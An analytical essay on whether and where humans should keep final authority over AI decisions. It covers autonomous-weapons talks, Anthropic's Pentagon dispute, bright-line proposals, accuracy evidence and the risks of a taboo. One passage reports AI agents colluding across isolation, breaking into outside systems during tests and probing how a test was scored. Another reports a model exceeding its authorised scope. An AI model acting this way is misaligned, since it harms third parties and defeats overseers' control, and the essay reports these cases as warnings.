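People who want limits on military AI have mostly written standards. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It captures what campaigners care about, since it excludes a soldier who presses a button without knowing why, but it doesn't specify how much the soldier must know. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That level can be low, since the directive doesn't require a human to approve each target. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release the weapon.

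President Biden and President Xi came closer to a rule in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement concerns a single decision, and a journalist could tell from one sentence what would break it, even though it isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention, so the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this definition excludes many military drones and includes some weapons that don't use AI.

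In September 2026 an expert group from the convention's member states agreed on a description of such weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair explained that the description depends on whether a system can attack in this way, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the description by calling the autonomous setting a backup. The chair also distinguished systems by who picks the targets. Soldiers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets themselves. If they instead tell the weapon to look for a type of vehicle, the system chooses the targets and falls within the description.

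The group had more trouble saying what human control requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had earlier asked whether a human could exercise control before the system selects its target. If so, a person who set the mission in the morning could be in control of an attack that afternoon. The final text refers to both control and human judgment, but governments interpreted it differently. Turkey said that these words don't require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting a week after the report, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods. India warned against stigmatising new technologies, which is what a taboo would do.

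The clearest limits fared worst in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. An earlier draft would have restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is always a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers one day may carry children the next. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for this limit to be restored and for a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text further, and the final version dropped its references to ethics, predictability and explainability.

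The decision then passed to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties had supported negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They may recommend making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the conference didn't commit to that. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

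A vague standard suits a process like this, because governments that disagree can all sign it. After years of discussion, the diplomats settled on words that each government can read its own way, whereas the enemies in Schelling's argument had to find a limit that both would recognise without discussion. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have already attacked people in some conflicts, and outsiders often can't tell how far a human was involved. By Schelling's argument, if such attacks become normal before governments agree, "none" will no longer be an available limit.

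### A company draws its own line

While the diplomats argued over wording, Anthropic tried to enforce a line by contract. In negotiations with the Pentagon over a $200 million deal, it insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, under a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage.

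Anthropic sued in March 2026, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the label. She said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled for Anthropic again and called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). But the government won a separate case in Washington on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

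That case depended on a broader law, which covers anyone able to disrupt technology the government relies on, whatever their motives. The majority accepted that commanders might not be able to count on Claude for a lawful mission, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The August order remained in effect, so the company had won under one law and lost under another.

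Anthropic kept its line even though its executives have said that the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars. Yet the company doesn't claim that autonomous weapons are wrong whatever their benefits. It argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets, an objection that would no longer apply if next year's models were. A single company's refusal also does little to keep humans in charge, because the customer can go elsewhere. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, notes that even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to do so.

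Both sides could also claim to defend human authority. Anthropic wanted a person to choose each target, while the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining the armed forces, which in a democracy answer to elected leaders. A taboo requiring only that humans make the decisions doesn't specify which humans should make them.

### Five candidates

A line on delegation is more likely to hold if it concerns a discrete act, people can describe the act in one sentence, and few cases are borderline. The table applies these tests to five narrow lines and to human final authority as a whole.

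| What humans must keep | Is there a discrete act? | The line in a sentence | Borderline cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Only a human may order a nuclear launch | Few |
| Lethal force | Yes, but thousands in a war | No machine may choose whom to kill | Many |
| Criminal sentences | Yes | Only a judge may sentence an offender | Some |
| Making law | The vote is one, the drafting isn't | Only people may vote on laws | Few about votes, many about content |
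| Power to shut a system down | No, but people can test for it | Nobody may run a machine that people can't switch off | Some |
| Final authority in general | No | No machine may make a decision that people can't overrule | Almost unlimited |

A bright line is easiest to draw for **nuclear launch**. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows none has let a machine decide to fire them, so the limit can still be a total ban. The hardest borderline case is automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviets reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers. The line wouldn't stop a machine from influencing the decision, though. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*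 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to connect nuclear command to a network that uses AI to analyse information for commanders. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from such a network could give the order himself but have little choice.

Drawing the line at **lethal force** has more support than the borderline cases suggest, since fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. But soldiers have long used weapons that kill without a human picking the target. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human order. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once told a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring neutrons from the warheads. But the only difference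 between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be its software.

The ICRC's narrower line, against weapons that a person's presence can trigger, is easier to apply. It closely follows the wording of the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It would still let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside, because the tank would trigger the weapon. Clear wording also can't stop states from abandoning a line when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine treaty.

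A judge announces each criminal sentence in open court, to a named person, so a machine that took her place would be hard to miss. Less visible influences are harder to classify. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as the estimate doesn't determine the sentence. But it is hard to tell when an estimate has done so. Formulas also constrained judges long before AI. From 1987 to 2005 American federal judges generally had to choose sentences from a grid of 258 boxes, based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Anyone drawing a line against machine sentencing would have to explain why a grid is acceptable and software isn't. One possible answer is that people wrote the grid and anyone could read it.

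**Making law** centres on a clear act, the vote, but reserving that act for humans may not protect much. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Elected humans cast every vote, so the council hadn't crossed the line. A broader rule against machine drafting would need to deal with spelling corrections, translations and suggested clauses, and it would soon turn into a standard.

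**The power to shut a system down** is an ability, while the others are things people do, so people could lose it without noticing until they needed it. But they can test it, as they test a fire alarm. A hospital could turn off its bed-allocating system for one day a month and have doctors draw up the lists. If the managers kept postponing the test because the wards couldn't cope, everybody would know that the power was gone. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a system that engineers need a week's preparation to stop, or one that a foreign supplier controls. A bright line is still attractive here because it protects people's ability to correct mistakes about everything else.

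### Why final authority as a whole is too broad

"Human final authority" fails all three tests, although it sounds simpler than any of these. It describes a relationship between people and machines across millions of decisions, and nobody can point to the moment when it ends. It is also too late for a rule that machines may decide nothing, because airbags already inflate without the driver's approval and bank software blocks suspicious payments before customers know about them. Hardly anyone wants a veto over an airbag, so defenders of the rule would have to limit it to important decisions. They would then have to argue about which decisions are important with opponents who have an interest in keeping the list short.

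The hospital could adopt a narrower rule: "No hospital may sign a contract that forbids its doctors to overrule a machine." This covers only the act of signing, and a lawyer could check compliance in an afternoon. It would rule out the contract the company first offered. It wouldn't stop managers from sending a doctor forty lists an hour, so the hospital would still need standards for time and information, and someone independent to apply them. But people could argue over whether a doctor should get two minutes or three without putting the ban itself in doubt.

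Narrow lines also leave a lot uncovered, and people may treat whatever they don't cover as permitted. The economic and cultural changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues consist largely of decisions about hiring, lending, prices and news, which none of the five lines covers. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile, criminal sentence and vote while machines made nearly all the decisions that shape how its citizens live.

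## Does insisting on human decision-makers cost lives and welfare?

People would benefit from letting machines make most decisions if machines made them better than humans do. In the trials of the bed-allocating system, the doctors' corrections mostly made the lists worse, so a hospital that insists on those corrections will probably lose patients it could have saved. These deaths are easy to tolerate because nobody will know which patients would have lived. The patients never agreed to accept a higher risk of death for a principle about who should govern, and most would probably have preferred the more accurate list.

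The argument applies on a far larger scale to roads, where nearly 40,000 Americans die each year. If a taboo on machine drivers delayed a technology that could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 10,000 preventable deaths, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million per statistical life. Anyone who defends human authority has to show that the loss is smaller than it looks, or that people get something in return that justifies it.

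### Cars without drivers

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, has published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets in five American urban areas up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone (55 fewer). They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so many of the people who benefit never chose to ride in a driverless car.

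The company has an interest in these results, but independent researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took the crash reports that companies must file, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, adds that driverless vehicles were unlikely to have struck the other vehicle or to have been the main contributor to the crash.

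Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures for human drivers include old cars and distracted drivers, and think the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. If so, fitting ordinary cars with it would save some of the same lives and leave people driving. But a city that bans Waymo today keeps its current drivers and cars, including drunk drivers, so the average for human drivers is a fair comparison for that decision.

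The figures provide little evidence about deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyze fatal crashes separately from other serious ones. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over those 271 million miles.

Waymo's passengers no longer drive, and they have no authority over individual manoeuvres except that they can ask the car to pull over. Humans at the company still decide where the cars may drive and in what weather.

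### Doctors who work with machines

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, using AI improved results while radiologists still made the final decision. Two radiologists normally read each scan. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two.

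The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that screening with AI was no worse by more than a small margin, but it doesn't establish that screening with AI was better. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

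Many scans no longer had a second human reader, but the radiologists kept final authority. Insisting on two human readers would therefore take much of their time for no visible benefit. We can't tell from the trial what is lost by insisting on one human reader, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

Experiments on diagnosis do test the AI alone. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested Google's model on 302 difficult published cases. The model alone included the right diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases, compared with 51.7% for doctors who used the model and 36.1% for doctors without it.

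*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference. In the study, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients in written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, and about the same as GPT-4 by itself. In both experiments, the assisted doctors made the final decisions, and the AI worked alone only as a comparison.

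Tests on written cases favour the machine, because somebody has already examined the patient and noted what matters. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Chatbots that received the full scenario identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same chatbots identified one in less than 34.5%. Participants often left out important details. So a machine that outperforms doctors on written cases may still need a skilled person to question the patient, though that person doesn't necessarily need the power to overrule it.

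### Why adding a human can make things worse

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was small (a standardised effect of −0.23). Combinations tended to lose when the task was to make a decision and did better when it was to create something, such as a text. They gained when the human alone was better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better.

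In nearly all these experiments, the human saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. The losses are therefore evidence about the harm of giving humans final authority, and they probably occur because people can't reliably tell which suggestions to reject. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. AI alone will outperform people working alone on more and more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks on which adding a human did harm. But Goh and colleagues found no clear loss with a newer model, so the harm isn't inevitable.

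Bail decisions provided a famous early example. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a guess about how he will behave. In New York City, they are supposed to consider only whether he will return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on cases from the city. They estimated that following it would cut failures to return by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or allow the city to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to return.

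The study only simulated taking both the task and the final authority away from judges. Its estimate also depends on inferring how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who had the power to overrule an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Whether a veto saves or loses lives can therefore depend on which doctor uses it. A hospital could give more time to the doctors whose past corrections helped.

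### Failures that averages miss

These comparisons count errors one case at a time, which works for human decision-makers because they mostly make different mistakes. When one doctor misjudges a patient, a doctor at another hospital will probably still judge her own patient correctly. But machines running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day.

Waymo's cars have had several such faults. On 20 April 2026, an empty one detected water on a flooded road with a 40-mph limit, slowed down and drove on. All 3,791 driverless vehicles had the same defect, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In Austin, the school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, Michigan Public (2025) reports. One drove past while a student who had just crossed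 in front of it was still in the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a third fault, which could send cars at speed into freeway construction zones.

None of this cancels out the 841 injury crashes avoided. The uniform software also made the faults easier to correct. Waymo restricted all its cars on the day of the flood, long before it had a permanent repair, whereas nobody can correct every human driver overnight. Waymo took longer to correct the fault involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations, the first on 25 September, and the new software reached the last cars on 17 November. This fault had caused no collisions, but a different one might cause some within those seven weeks.

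AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, failed more alarmingly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

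Admissions software has far less opportunity to attack anyone, and the companies had given these agents hacking tasks. But the July attack shows how wrong it can be to assume that errors are independent, since copies of one system went wrong together and helped each other. A high average score on the assigned tasks would not have revealed the danger. A human veto over each step would hardly have helped either, because nobody could have read 70,000 messages in time. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, but it did not work out that they were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

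### What people want besides accuracy

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The bail algorithm predicted who would miss a court date, but a judge may also care whether a defendant will lose his job while in jail, and better predictions can't settle how much that matters. The hospital's system might be excellent at maximising five-year survival when the public would prefer to count a whole lifetime. Somebody has to be able to change that goal, and patients need to know whom to ask. If nobody is accountable for the lists, a mistaken goal can last for years while the system's measured accuracy stays high.

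Some philosophers think software could help with moral questions too. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* describes and rejects a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg. Surveys would establish which facts about a kidney patient people consider morally relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list, and which they don't, such as race. Researchers would correct the answers for bias, then train a system on them and on explicit ethical rules.

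DeVita replies that people acquire moral knowledge by living among other people, and that this knowledge can't be reduced to data. He imagines an emergency room after a road accident, where doctors keep revising their priorities and their understanding of the facts as patients arrive. He describes the work fairly, but his conclusion that a machine can't do it is a prediction about performance, and the hospital's trials, if sound, are evidence against it.

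Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing a life-changing decision to AI degrades human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same decision as an expert, so no trial could refute her objection. In her view, doctors owe patients recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. To give it, a doctor has to understand what the decision means for this patient's life and endorse the decision as her own. A doctor who only reads out the AI's answer hasn't done this, and the AI can't do it for her.

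Susienka thinks the doctor loses something too, because people who stop making hard decisions lose the ability to make them and no longer feel responsible for their society. She adds that having to apply a rule to a particular person keeps open the question of whether the rule is right. A judge who has to sentence a young offender to twenty years may start to doubt the law, whereas a machine would sentence thousands of offenders under the same law without anyone having to face them.

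This last point gives even a strict utilitarian a reason to keep some humans on individual cases, since doubts of this kind lead to better rules. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Susienka objects that statistics describe categories of people and give no information about any individual case, but doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients. And protecting dignity does little for a patient who dies because of a doctor's mistake.

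She doesn't treat dignity as outweighing every other consideration. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that a person who has suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge. She would let the public decide which cases need a human. She also doubts that letting people override the machine is enough, because they seldom do. Her view therefore supports giving doctors the time and training to consider a case, but not merely requiring them to sign off on it.

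### How likely must a disaster be?

The errors a human veto adds can be weighed against the errors it prevents. Suppose a region makes 100,000 admissions decisions a year. The machine alone gets 2% of them wrong, and a human veto raises this to 3%, adding 1,000 errors a year. Suppose also that the machine could fail badly, perhaps after a faulty update, and cause 50,000 errors in one year.

If the yearly chance of that failure is p and the veto would stop it completely, the veto prevents 50,000 × p errors a year on average. It prevents more than it causes when

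50,000 × p > 1,000, or p > 2%.

The veto would therefore be justified if failures happened more often than once in 50 years. If the doctors noticed the problem late and prevented only half of the 50,000 errors, failures would have to happen more often than once in 25 years (p > 4%).

The threshold depends just as much on how many errors the safeguard causes in normal years. Suppose the hospitals drop the veto and instead switch the machine off one day a month to keep doctors able to take over. If unaided doctors get 5% of the roughly 3,300 decisions affected each year wrong, instead of 2%, the drill causes about 100 extra errors a year. The table gives the yearly chance of failure above which each safeguard is worthwhile.

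| Share of the 50,000 errors prevented | Veto over every case (1,000 extra errors) | Monthly shutdown drill (100 extra errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2% | 0.2% |
| Half | 4% | 0.4% |
| A tenth | 20% | 2% |

All these figures are invented, and the real value of p is unknown. A good record can't establish it soon enough, because it would take about 150 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of failure was below 2%. Data from other hospitals with the same software wouldn't shorten the wait by much if the software would fail at all of them together.

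Better machines weaken the case for the veto. If the machine's error rate fell to 1% while the rate with a veto stayed at 3%, the veto would cause 2,000 extra errors and the threshold would double. In the veto's favor, 50,000 errors in one year might be more than fifty times as bad as 1,000, because hospitals would run out of staff to correct them. The calculation also leaves out dignity and the slower loss of power that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

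A veto that exists only in name is a bad arrangement under any assumptions. The hospital pays a doctor to review an AI's lists, but if she approves every one, she neither adds nor prevents errors.

### Expensive and cheap forms of authority

Human authority has greater drawbacks when doctors must approve every case than when they review only some. At three minutes per patient, reconsidering 100,000 decisions a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time doctors. A region could afford to employ them, so the bigger problem is the extra errors they would introduce wherever the machine is better than the people correcting it. Doctors could avoid many of those errors by reviewing only cases where they have information the machine lacks, such as a sudden change in a patient's condition, along with a random sample and any case a patient or relative disputes.

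Requiring humans to set the rules does much less harm than requiring them to decide each case. A committee may need a few weeks to decide how much a young patient's later years should count, and its decision changes every list at once. Its members don't have to predict who will survive better than the machine does, but they do need information, which is often missing. IIHS points out that self-driving car companies in America must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies' cars are safer than human drivers, so the public has no sound basis for deciding where those cars may go.

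Who holds this power also matters. Waymo itself decided to restrict its cars after the flood and to recall them, and it could have decided not to, unless a regulator intervened. A hospital that leaves the ranking rules to its supplier keeps no authority over them, however quickly the supplier corrects its mistakes.

Keeping the power to shut a system down does little harm as long as people can still do the work, but they may lose that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. After their centres introduced AI, the share of examinations without it in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain the fall, but it is a reason to hold the monthly drill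 even when nothing has gone wrong. Actually using the power can also be expensive. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch when a new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Dignity is the best remaining reason to have a person consider every case, but it is a stronger reason for some decisions than for others. A judge can spend a day on a sentence without anyone dying because of the delay. A car that has to brake for a child can't wait for a person to decide, and few parents would want it to. Allocating intensive-care beds falls in between. The hospital could let the machine's list stand in most cases and still have a doctor see each patient it turns away, with the power to stop the refusal if she can't defend it to the family. But the hospital shouldn't accept a contract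 that also takes away its power to change the ranking rules or switch the system off. Keeping those powers would lead to few deaths in normal years and could save many lives in a bad one.

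## What could go wrong if human control were made sacred on purpose?

A hospital that can switch off its AI system will keep receiving offers to give up that power. People who expect the offers to become more tempting may want doctors to stop considering them, and could try to make human control sacred through oaths, lessons and public condemnation. If they succeeded, doctors would be hard to persuade to give up control, but the value would also be difficult to correct if it were mistaken, and most of the people bound by it would never have chosen it.

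A commenter on *Sacred values of future AIs* defends reverence by arguing that if people treated democracy as one good among others, nearly every elected government and army would find strong reasons to take control directly, partly because each would expect its opponents to move first. Someone replied that a society that merely valued democracy would treat protecting it as an engineering problem, and would do it better. The commenter answers that the Russian Tsar rigged elections to his parliament, and that governments have failed to fix their budget deficits, a goal people value but don't revere. The Tsar is a poor example, since he hardly valued democracy. Deficits are a better one, because a government benefits from borrowing now and has to repay later, much as a hospital would benefit now from delegating to AI and face the consequences later.

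### Closed minds

Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, argues that people who oppose AI regardless of its consequences are leaving discussions that need them. Similarly, a doctor who walks out when a colleague presents the hospital's trial results can't point out that the trials left out children. In his introduction to the essay, Inzlicht complains that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions about AI.

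Absolute certainty also has a mixed record. It has helped people resist slavery and torture, but many people have condemned homosexuality with the same certainty, and evidence that homosexuality harmed nobody didn't change their minds. In her later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and moralization.

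Defenders of a taboo can reply that a commitment is useful because people don't reopen it under pressure. Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, observes that people who don't drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. A recovering alcoholic at a party can reasonably refuse to hear the case for one glass of wine, because he knows he will judge it badly with the glass in front of him. Hospital managers may likewise judge delegation to AI badly when they are short of money and a salesman is in the room.

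But the alcoholic can still discuss his rule with his doctor on Monday. The outrage at Robert's hesitation suggests that a taboo might make this conversation shameful too, which would prevent people from finding out whether they still needed the rule. Opponents of AI may at least listen to moral arguments. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that changing their attitudes requires addressing moral concerns as well as practical ones.

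Whether human control should be made sacred depends largely on whether AI is, as Inzlicht calls it, a normal technology. If a hospital can withdraw an AI system as easily as a faulty drug, it can take the risk of experimenting, and refusing to consider AI mostly means that more people die. If delegation to AI is hard to reverse, people have more reason to commit in advance to keeping control.

### When compromise looks like betrayal

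Moral conviction can make people stubborn even about issues where compromise seems easy. Sloman describes a study in which the political scientist Timothy Ryan asked Americans whether the government should rescue Social Security, the public pension scheme, by raising taxes or by cutting benefits. Participants who saw the issue in more moral terms were more resistant to compromise and wanted to punish politicians who compromised. Relatively few of those with strong convictions would take extra money in return for letting the researchers donate to an opposing lobby group.

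Ryan measured existing attitudes, so the stubbornness may have had other causes. Another political scientist, Morgan Marietta, ran an experiment that is more informative about deliberate campaigns. He gave undergraduates either absolutist or consequence-based arguments on issues such as guns and the death penalty. The absolutist arguments didn't change their opinions, but made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for normal democratic politics. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to make human control sacred so that people keep governing themselves.

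Sloman admits to feeling this way about electric cars. He thinks governments should require them and that citizens shouldn't interfere. Very occasionally, people with sacred values go much further, as Paul Hill did when he killed an abortion doctor and the doctor's bodyguard.

Marietta also concludes that sacred rhetoric increases citizens' participation, and a norm against delegation would need people willing to campaign for it. Compromise can also be unwise. If the hospital compromised with the company every year by giving the machine half of the decisions the doctors still made, the doctors would keep only about 3% of their original decisions after five years.

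### Could it become one party's cause?

A norm that belongs to one party is likely to weaken whenever the other party wins. In the United States, the wish for human control doesn't yet divide people by party. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two thirds of 1,330 citizens surveyed in 2026 said the government had done too little to restrain AI. The parties barely differed on this, though they differed by 65 to 76 percentage points on other issues.

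The parties differ more in their opinions about AI in general. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and an October 2026 poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
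| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2025) | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Against a data centre in their community (2026) | 76% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |
| AI is bad for society (2026) | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI (2026) | 68% | 55% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction (2026) | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

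The questions differ, so the table can't establish that the parties are moving apart. Other surveys suggest that they are in some respects. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats thought much less of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. That reversal came after a Republican became president, so some people may be judging AI policy by who is in charge of it.

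In the November 2026 congressional elections, many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry and won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a congressman who wants to protect Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Talking Points Memo describes a survey in which 48% of people who opposed data centres in their communities planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Among people with similar politics and backgrounds, those who opposed data centres were still more likely to vote Democratic.

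Data centres have little to do with who makes decisions. When people explained why they opposed them, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers. But a politician could easily defend a doctor's right to overrule a machine in the same speech as attacks on water use and billionaires, and voters who dislike the attacks may reject the doctor's right too. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China important. If they came to treat national strength as sacred, they would see giving up a faster military AI as a tragic trade-off.

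The partisan division isn't complete. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, though they mostly voted for Republicans anyway. Advocates of human control could work with politicians from both parties and keep their demand separate from other complaints about AI. They would probably have to turn down some help from whichever party was benefiting from the issue.

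### Which humans?

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Human authority over machines could also become a way for some people to control others. Suppose the hospital's senior doctors have been giving beds to the relatives of donors, and an outside auditor wants to compare their lists with the machine's. If human judgment is sacred, the doctors can call the audit an insult to it. A president could use the same excuse to reject software that counts how often his police stop people without cause.

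Companies can also use a sacred cause to improve their image. Awomosu's *Vatican Washing*, a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic has held round tables with Catholic theologians and that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the partnership "Vatican washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The accusation doesn't establish that the company is insincere. But a firm that helps to define human control could favour a definition that its products already meet, such as one that counts an engineer at its headquarters as the human in charge of the hospital's beds.

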